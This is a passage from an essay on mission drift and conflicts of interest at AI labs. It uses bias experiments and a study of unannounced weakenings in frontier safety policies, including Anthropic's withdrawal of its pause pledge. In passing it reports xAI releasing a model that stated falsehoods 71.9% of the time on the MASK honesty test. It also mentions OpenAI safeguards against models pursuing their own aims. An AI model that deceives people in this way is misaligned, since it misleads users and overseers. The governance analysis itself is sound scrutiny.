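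Their finding of no general drift deserves some caution. It relies mainly on the average loan, which Armendáriz and Szafarz showed can mislead in both directions. Lenders also sought ratings mainly to attract outside funding, so the sample may not represent other lenders, and those with smaller loans may have joined the sample later. Wagenaar (2012) used a larger set of 1,558 lenders over 15 years and compared those that converted from non-profit to for-profit with those that remained non-profit. The converts made larger loans and had a smaller share of women among their borrowers. Both results can be true, because an industry's average can hold steady while a minority of its members changes. Wagenaar's result is closer to OpenAI's situation, though lenders that chose to convert may have differed from the others in ways that also affect whom they lend to.

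This suggests that outsiders should measure what the mission was supposed to produce, here the number of poor people who get affordable loans, instead of a convenient proxy. They also need a mission specific enough that the organisation could fail it. *Redefining mission drift in microfinance*, a study of the Bangladeshi lender ASA, found that ASA was reaching its target clients but had defined them so broadly that most of the population qualified. An AI lab's mission to benefit all of humanity is similarly hard to fail.

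Anthropic's case for building frontier models resembles a claim of cross-subsidy, in which commercial products make safety research possible by paying for it. One test of this claim is whether safety work grew along with revenue or lost staff and computing power to the products. Revenue and the size of the largest model can't test it, just as average loan size can't in microfinance, because they rise whether the claim is true or false.

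The comparison is too favourable to the labs in one respect. A loan to a shopkeeper at worst uses up money that a farmer could have borrowed, whereas a more capable AI model may add to the danger that the lab was founded to reduce. So a lab has to show both that its safety work has grown and that this work outweighs any danger its products add. Nobody can count the disasters that didn't happen, so outsiders will have to settle for partial measures, such as how well a safeguard holds up when independent experts attack it.

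### Reading the same file from opposite sides

People at the lab would still have to interpret better measures. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence on how a stake in the outcome affects such interpretation.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, put 98 MBA students in pairs on opposite sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew the other had too. Each then guessed how much a judge had awarded on the same evidence, with a reward for accuracy. The pair had half an hour to settle. Every five minutes of delay cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the outcome counted towards their grades.

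Among the 26 pairs who received no further help, the student playing the motorcyclist predicted a judge's award about $21,800 higher, on average, than the student playing the driver did. Nine of these pairs failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, predictions differed by about $6,600 in pairs who settled and about $41,800 in pairs who didn't.

The same researchers, with Colin Camerer, had already tested when the bias arises in an experiment published in 1995. Of the pairs of students who learned their sides before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned their sides only after reading it and making their guesses. Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) and concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (1992), Thompson and Loewenstein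 had reported a similar bias in memory, with negotiators recalling more of the facts that favoured their own side.

Self-serving judgement can also affect how AI labs weigh evidence. An employee who reads a report on whether a model is dangerous knows which answer would let the company launch it. An interest in launching may affect what she notices as she reads, before she argues for any conclusion. A colleague who reviews only her argument will not see what she overlooked, so reviewers need access to the underlying results.

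In the remaining 23 pairs of the 1997 experiment, the students read a warning that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. Only one of these pairs failed to settle, and the two sides' predictions no longer differed in a consistent direction. The listing probably caused most of this effect, because in earlier experiments Babcock and Loewenstein had only told students about the bias, and that made no difference. Those students expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to believe they were immune themselves.

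So an executive who says he has taken his incentives into account offers little reassurance. It would be more informative if the lab had listed the best arguments against a decision before making it. But a company that expects to publish such a list may fill it with objections it can easily answer, whereas the students had no reason to make their lists look good.

Professionals are not obviously better at this. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to choose comparable districts that supported its own case. A lab that compares its safety policy with its competitors' policies makes the same sort of choice when it decides which competitors to include.

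### Auditors who believed their own valuations

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of the public, but the company pays the bill. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five difficult cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half to imagine that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

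The difference is modest, a little over a third of a standard deviation, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, showed no statistically significant effect. But the pressure was also very mild, since the client was imaginary and nobody gained or lost anything. The auditors also had most of the reasons one would expect to make them careful. Their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

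A second experiment better distinguishes sincere rationalization from lying. Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and had them act out the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation that the clients would never see. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents would earn an extra $3 if their private valuation was close to the panel's.

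Even in private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, which suggests they weren't just exaggerating for their clients' benefit. The agents admitted to some bias, but their own estimates of how far their roles had moved their valuations account for only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

Money does not seem to have been the main cause. Agents on a fixed fee were also biased, and tying an agent's pay to the client's success did not significantly increase the bias. But the experiment spread 56 agents over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. In a third experiment, all agents received a fixed fee, and their private valuations still differed by about $5 million. Over half of the agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only a quarter of all agents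 came that close.

So removing employees' shares at AI labs would not remove the conflict of interest. An employee who owns no equity still works for one side, as do her colleagues. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way such conflicts compromise professionals without their realising the extent of it.

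The experiments suggest that many people who rationalize believe the reasons they give, so sincerity is weak evidence against rationalization. Suppose an observer thinks that a lab's leaders would sincerely believe their stated reason 95% of the time if they had updated on evidence, and 80% of the time if they had rationalized. She then learns, perhaps from private messages, that they are sincere. The likelihood ratio for rationalization is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, so if she started at 50% for rationalization, she should now be at 46%. These figures are invented, but sincerity could change her estimate much only if she thought that most rationalizers know they are lying.

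These results may not carry over fully to AI labs. The prizes in the experiments were a few dollars or part of a grade. Executives at AI labs may stand to gain billions, which gives them more reason to want a particular answer, but they also have months to think, expert staff and a reputation to lose if they are badly wrong. The experiments also tested individuals, whereas a board or a policy team makes a lab's decisions. A group might correct its members' errors if some of them have no stake in the outcome, but if they all have the same interest, each may find the others' agreement reassuring. An average over dozens of people also can't show that a particular executive is biased, and some agents in these experiments gave good valuations.

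The labs' problem is harder in one way, because nobody has an outside standard to check estimates of the risk from a future AI model against. The experimenters could compare the students' and agents' estimates with a judge's award or a panel's valuation. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgement, so they doubted that stricter accounting standards would help much.

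### Why disclosing the conflict may not help

A common remedy is to have people declare their interests and let the audience adjust. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in 2005 with jars of coins. One group of students estimated how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance. Another group, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. When an adviser stood to gain from a high estimate, the researchers sometimes told the estimator so.

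Disclosure made the advice worse, because advisers who had disclosed their conflict of interest recommended higher figures than those who had not. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and his colleagues suggested that some advisers may have exaggerated to counter the discount they expected, and that some may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning. In his dissertation under Loewenstein and Moore, Cain later asked which organisational settings make these effects better or worse.

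The experiment doesn't show that conflicts should stay secret, because outside it, someone who learns of an adviser's conflict can look for another adviser. An AI lab also faces the same readers repeatedly, so it has more to lose from exaggerating than a student who will never see the estimator again. But a reader who learns that an employee defending a lab's decision holds equity knows which way the defence is likely to lean, but not by how much. She would do better to find someone who has seen the same evidence and owns no shares.

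## Comparing successive versions of safety policies

Frontier safety frameworks are public, so an outsider can study how they change without having to trust anyone at the lab. She can compare a new version with the old one, see what happened to each commitment, and check whether the lab mentioned the change.

So far, a reader can compare successive versions for only a few companies. Twenty companies have agreed to publish a safety policy, most of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do, lists twelve that have done so. The most systematic comparison is *Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu found more than one version from seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. The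 study covers twelve of their revisions and 710 commitments.

### Tracing a single commitment

In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss every six months how the framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to "at least every twelve months".

To trace a commitment like this one, Zhu looks for the passage in the new version that covers the same practice. The company may have kept the commitment unchanged, strengthened it, weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu also searches the new version for commitments that the old one lacked. Any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice counts as a commitment, whether the verb is "must" or "may".

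A change is *material* if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Rewording and renumbering alone don't count. Microsoft's edit is a material weakening because the discussion is now required only half as often. Under Zhu's rules, an edit that strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another counts as a weakening.

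Some of the rules settle ambiguous cases. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the commitment, so dropping an item is a material change, but treats a list that begins with "for example" as only an illustration.

The next step is to read the company's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up copy of the text. Zhu classes a change as *announced* if someone who had read only this account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction, *partly announced* if the account covers the subject but omits the direction or the substance, and *silent* otherwise. Microsoft's changelog had the line "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which Zhu counts as partly announced because a reader could learn from it that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled.

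People could reasonably disagree about whether a vague mention is enough, so there are two rates:

> strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes
>
> lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its RSP with version 3.0, it made 86 material changes. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 58 / 86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which does not, is 27 / 86, or 31%.

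### How much the companies left out

Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them. xAI therefore has no rate of silent changes, even though its readers learned the least about what had changed.

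| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
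| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The rates depend partly on how finely one divides a policy. Counting only whether each section has changed lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

A lab's account of its policy changes can be long and still leave some out. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words. In the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic said it was reinforcing what had worked and adding new measures for "transparency and accountability". But it didn't mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate document written to comply with the law, where they are shorter and vaguer.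 The account doesn't connect these to the earlier commitments.

Even an announced change can be hard to spot. Version 2.2 included a promise to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as one possible security measure. Zhu counts the promise's removal as announced because Anthropic had said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader of that phrase would know that Anthropic had relaxed some promises but could hardly guess that this was one of them.

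Anthropic did much more to explain why its policy had changed than to list what had changed, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledged. Laws in California and the European Union already require companies to explain revisions, and Zhu argues that they should also require a list of the changes.

A *redline*, a copy of the text with every edit marked, comes closest to such a list. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. In its version history, Anthropic described the main changes, mentioned "smaller edits for style and clarity" and promised to log all further changes. But the version history and the changelog omitted one of the five changes and did not give the direction of another.

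A change to a safety policy can seem unannounced to a reader who checks only one of the files documenting it. In 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might have abandoned an early promise about ASL-4, one of its stricter tiers of safeguards. He later clarified that Anthropic's version history didn't highlight the change, but a redline linked from the same page did discuss it.

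### Some of the edits

Google DeepMind's framework includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under version 2.0, a model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 shortened the first phrase to "has been used" and replaced the second with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

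Under the old wording, an outsider could compare the pace of progress with a known period and look for something like a doubling. Now they would have to ask DeepMind which period it means and how much acceleration is substantial. The "2x" was only an example, and DeepMind may have decided that nobody could measure it reliably. Removing the word "can" may matter just as much. Read literally, the new wording means that a model that could double the pace of research doesn't reach the threshold until someone has used it to do so.

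Stelling and colleagues found that the same revision weakened the policy in other ways. DeepMind replaced three named internal councils that oversaw its safety decisions with an "appropriate governance function". It had promised to update its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) through adversarial testing and new threat models, but now says it "may" do so if it thinks this is necessary. It also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk competitors' models already pose.

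OpenAI's April 2025 revision shows how a controversial change can be easier to find than a technical one. OpenAI disclosed in its twelve-item changelog that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Fortune reported the clause the next day. None of the twelve items covers footnote 6. Under that footnote, if OpenAI has rated a model below its "High" danger threshold, new models made by training it further, compressing it, or using its outputs to teach a smaller model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

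This footnote may often be sensible, because a compressed copy is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original. But further training can add abilities, so the footnote exempts some models that deserve another evaluation. The exemption also saves time and money. OpenAI's changelog gives no reason for it, so outsiders have no stated reason to test against later evidence.

Meta announced a change that looks more drastic. For models that reach its "high" risk threshold, it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations", and it put both phrases in its changelog. Meta had been less open in early 2025, when it replaced the published file of version 1.1 with an edited one under the same version number. One edit removed "match or" from the description of the models in scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable existing ones. Two copies of version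 1.1 could therefore contain different commitments. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname.

### Why weakenings are harder to see

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, companies weakened, removed or relocated the commitment in 230, or 75%. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting all of them as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%, but that would be too generous because some additions are easy to keep. Others matter more. GovAI points out that version 3.0 of the RSP introduced a public list of safety goals and sets out protections Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do.

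Companies were also less forthcoming about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies left out weakenings completely about as often as strengthenings, but they more often described weakenings vaguely, as Microsoft did with its "update cadence".

The companies' accounts therefore give a somewhat flattering picture. In the eight revisions with an account, 78% of all changes to existing commitments were weakenings, compared with 69% of those the companies fully announced.

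A standard statistical test suggests that chance would produce a gap this large between weakenings and strengthenings about 2% of the time. But the test assumes that the changes are independent, which isn't true of dozens of changes made by the same people in the same revision. The gap's appearance in seven of the eight revisions is better evidence that it isn't due to chance, although some of those revisions had only two or four strengthenings to compare.

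Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is *structural secrecy*, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her 1996 book on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. When work is divided among specialists, no one group can see how all the small departures from the rules add up. If this explanation is right, the people who write a changelog would record the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and overlook individual sentences. This would account for the many changes that companies mentioned only in general terms.

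The other explanation is *decoupling*, which John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. Organisations often separate the formal structure they show to outsiders from what they actually do. A company that cared mainly about how its framework looked would advertise the commitments it added and keep quieter about those it loosened. Zhu thinks decoupling better explains why weakenings are less visible than strengthenings, because structural secrecy gives no reason for that difference.

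There may be such a reason, however, because people rarely strengthen a promise by accident but can easily weaken one, for instance by cutting a list to save space. DeepMind's version 2.0 listed the information it would use to monitor a model after release, such as attempts at misuse. Version 3.0 keeps only the phrase "post-market monitoring". An editor who thought she was tidying the text wouldn't report this as a weakening. But if accidents were the main cause, we would expect companies to leave weakenings out altogether much more often than strengthenings, and they did so only slightly more often. Decoupling therefore still explains the gap slightly better than accidents do.

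Decoupling doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new parts of the policy, and says that leaving a change out implies nothing about motive. A lab that changed its mind for excellent reasons could still write a poor changelog. Structural secrecy would, if anything, make mission drift more likely, because staff who can't see the combined effect of their edits can't notice when those edits are moving the lab away from its mission.

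### How far to trust the counts

Anthropic's Claude models did most of the coding. They made the first pass, repeated it three times and supplied the second opinions. Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude was therefore helping to judge its own maker's policy, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since leaving Anthropic out lowers the weakening share from 75% to 67%.

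The coders agreed closely on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but less on what counts as announcing a change. On this last question, two further Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff requires at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

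The strict rate nevertheless changed little when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, falling from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The claim that companies fail to clearly identify most material changes is therefore much safer than any claim about how many they leave out entirely. Nobody has made the same count for other kinds of rules that companies write for themselves, so it's unclear whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

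Counting gives every commitment equal weight, so dropping a promise to pause training and doubling the interval between meetings each count as one weakening. Tracking a single sentence across versions can also mislead. Anthropic's first RSP contained a general commitment to pause if its safety procedures could not keep up. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced it with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu counts this as a silent weakening. But version 2.2 still contained a separate promise to pause training in certain circumstances, which Anthropic did not drop until version 3.0. A reader who saw only the first edit would think the pledge to pause had ended 16 months before it did.

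### When the text and the conduct part ways

The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a tracker called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced edits. Watchtower has no measure comparable to the silent revision rate, but it does record cases where a company appears to have broken its policy. Gallagher describes several of these cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

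In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they have reason to think false. A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026, it replaced the limit with general "risk acceptance criteria" with no such number, and it published no explanation. Someone comparing only the texts would date the weakening to June 2026, but xAI had stopped observing the limit ten months earlier, unless one accepts its argument about coding.

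A company can also narrow a commitment through interpretation, without changing the text. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cyber capabilities. Gallagher interpreted the framework to mean that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test for. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

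A company's conduct can also be better than its published policy suggests. Stelling and colleagues warn that a lab might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying its public documents. The three councils that DeepMind no longer names may still meet as often as before, and an outsider who has only the two versions of the framework can't tell whether they do.

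## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause is the best documented of the disputed changes. The company published each version of the policy, the person who led the revision wrote a long account of his reasons, and several employees argued about the revision in public under their own names.

### The pledge and its escape clauses

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build models before it could follow the safety procedures for their level. *Scaling* here means training larger and more capable models.

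The same version had a narrow *escape clause*, a condition written in advance under which a company may set a pledge aside. According to GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent it.

Anthropic widened the clause in version 2, from October 2024. A footnote to section 7.1.7 covered the possibility that a competitor "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, seriously endangering the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, on the reasoning that its models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

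| Version | Date | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it thought necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as one caused by a reckless actor |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | If a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | If competitors had not adopted the safeguards and Anthropic had no clear lead |

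### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the company's general pledge to pause. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

For AI that can automate research, for example, Anthropic has replaced an outcome it had to achieve before going ahead with a list of things it will work on. People had generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached the highest threshold in this area. Anthropic now recommends that protection to the industry. Anthropic itself plans exploratory security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and public reports on all of these.

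Anthropic also dropped an earlier threshold in the same area, which a model would have reached once it could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The company would then have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The remaining threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025 against weapons-related misuse and theft, and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether the company follows its main procedures. GovAI stresses that the company lowered none of the safeguards already in place; the weakening applies to future models.

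The main additions are a roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because it would add little to the risk from others, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs about the same.

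Anthropic says it would still hold itself to the stricter standard, even if this meant a delay, if it had a clear lead or was confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same. Jared Kaplan told TIME that if all competitors were "transparently doing the right thing", Anthropic was committed to doing as well or better. But Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for the company to know how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their unreleased models are. Anthropic could therefore be unable to confirm either condition when deciding whether to delay.

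### Competitors and governments

Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. This concern predates 2026. METR recommended an escape clause for this situation in 2023, and Anthropic included one in both earlier versions of its policy.

Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Competitors had followed Anthropic part of the way. In its announcement, Anthropic counts the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and some companies' filters against biological weapons as successes. So the first reason is a forecast that competitors would not accept the demanding part of the bargain. Outsiders can check that forecast only as more dangerous models appear.

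Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and, if the forecast came true, relied on the version 2 clause, but that clause required a competitor to cross a threshold first. As thezvi points out, Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross one, even if the extra risk is not small.

Karnofsky considered waiting and invoking the clause, and doesn't think that would obviously have been wrong. But he objected that staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans, one for the safeguards the company could achieve and one for those in the old policy. He also expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. GovAI adds that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate its own contribution to the risk. These objections are reasonable, but they concern the policy's design,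 and Anthropic could have raised them in 2024, when it wrote the clause.

The policy and its main author, Karnofsky, also describe the competition differently. Anthropic calls it a collective action problem, in which everyone might be safer if all the companies held back but no company can achieve this alone. Karnofsky doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but he declines to name them, so outsiders can't check the claim. If he is right, the companies that matter most are unlikely to take up Anthropic's offer to match its competitors' restraint.

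The second reason is that governments acted slowly. Anyone can check this, and it is partly true. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which was one of Anthropic's aims. Under the EU's code of practice, developers also undertake to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable. But Anthropic says safety has yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level in the United States.

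Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, conceded that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Karnofsky explains that the first RSP appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit and a US executive order on AI. That makes the company's early optimism understandable, but its later disappointment doesn't explain why the policy changed when it did, because Karnofsky calls that disappointment "pretty old news".

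Anthropic also had some influence over whether governments acted. GovAI argues that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's own reasoning implies, the company should be pushing harder for it. Another critic, I.M.J. McInnis, replied to Karnofsky that creating political will is part of a frontier developer's responsibility. A company that has done little to bring about regulation has a weaker case for treating the lack of regulation as external evidence.

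### Unclear tests and unwelcome results

Of Anthropic's reasons, the third, that its tests gave unclear answers, is the most likely to be a discovery. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a lengthy laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Karnofsky had not expected the grey zone between low and high risk to be so wide. Outside scientists can check this reason by running their own tests and examining the trial.

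Ambiguous tests are less clearly a reason to drop a pledge to pause. When the tests for ASL-3 were inconclusive, Anthropic took the cautious option and switched the safeguards on. The difference at the next level was how hard the requirements would be to meet. Anthropic says it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, whereas Karnofsky thought meeting the next requirements in time would mean pausing development, "potentially for years", or something close to it.

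A company that cared only about safety might also refuse to pause if it thought a pause would achieve nothing. Karnofsky believed that a company that paused without convincing evidence of danger would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its competitors raise money and recruit. But then the lack of clear evidence mattered mostly because pausing would do so much harm to the company's competitive position. Chris Painter of METR saw a danger in giving up clear thresholds. He told TIME that risk might now rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm.

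Karnofsky's essay gives a fourth reason that isn't in the company's announcement. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable calls.

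This pressure was easy to foresee, since any rule that punishes a company for finding a danger gives it a reason not to find one. Outsiders can hardly check how strong the pressure was without seeing how Anthropic made its decisions. Still, the admission deserves some weight, because a company looking for a flattering excuse would be unlikely to choose one that casts doubt on its own risk assessments.

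Anthropic could instead have removed the pressure by letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 provides for outside review of Risk Reports but requires it only in narrow circumstances. Impartial reviewers are hard to find, and Karnofsky worries that the company would have little recourse against an unreasonable one. Both problems would also apply to an outside judge of thresholds. But of the two ways to make its assessments more honest, Anthropic chose the one that also freed it from having to pause.

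### What employees had told people

In 2023, a critic complained online that the RSP didn't make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that "the conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. He also pointed out that Anthropic had committed to write the conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached that level.

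After the 2026 revision, Hubinger said people were misreading his reply, and that he had meant the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. His words allow that reading, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would actually do. The later conditions also never became clear. Anthropic says it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and GovAI says the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

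Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, compares Hubinger's defence to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages. A user asks whether the promise is reliable, and the owner tells him to read the text. A week later, the owner uses a clause that lets him change the privacy policy, then shares the messages.

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some also told him that Anthropic aimed to keep out state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't. Habryka said at the time that he thought this was unachievable. Most of these conversations were private, and he is a long-standing critic of the company, so his account alone would not settle much.

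But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has confirmed the general pattern. He wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the first version's text, presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those who had acted poorly. His admission is stronger evidence than Habryka's complaint, because he thinks the new policy is better and had little to gain by criticising how colleagues had described the old one. He does think Hubinger's reply is a bad example of this pattern.

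Hubinger had said there was a substantial chance that the policy would one day force Anthropic to pause, and he and Habryka set up a prediction market on this at Manifold. thezvi reported that the market probability was about 0% by April 2026. That price is weak evidence about the original pledge, because Anthropic had just removed the commitment that could have forced a pause. A price near zero in 2024 would have shown that informed outsiders already doubted the pledge.

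Karnofsky's record is more consistent. He was not at Anthropic when it wrote the first RSP, and he told critics that his earlier writing had generally discussed escape clauses. In a report on if-then commitments, he had suggested wording that would release a company from its commitments if a developer that ignored such rules was close to building more capable models. He also says a voluntary pause by a few companies was never a core goal. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky has been consistent.

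This clears Karnofsky of changing his story, but it doesn't help the company much. Its employees presented the policy as binding, and few of the people they spoke to would have looked up an outside adviser's views on escape clauses. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* speculated that Karnofsky may have been consistent in a less comfortable way. On this account, he never wanted Anthropic to pause alone but thought it useful for the policy to say that it would, because this would make staff work harder on safeguards. Karnofsky does write that most of the old policy's force came from staff knowing that the company had publicly declared a goal.

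Karnofsky also said he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of people who had made important plans because of the pledge. Critics could strengthen their case by documenting some. But the complaint that Anthropic gave a false impression doesn't depend on such examples, and Karnofsky has accepted that complaint.

### Three suspicious dates

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, this was its first model to trigger ASL-3, so the company had relaxed the security requirement just before first having to meet it.

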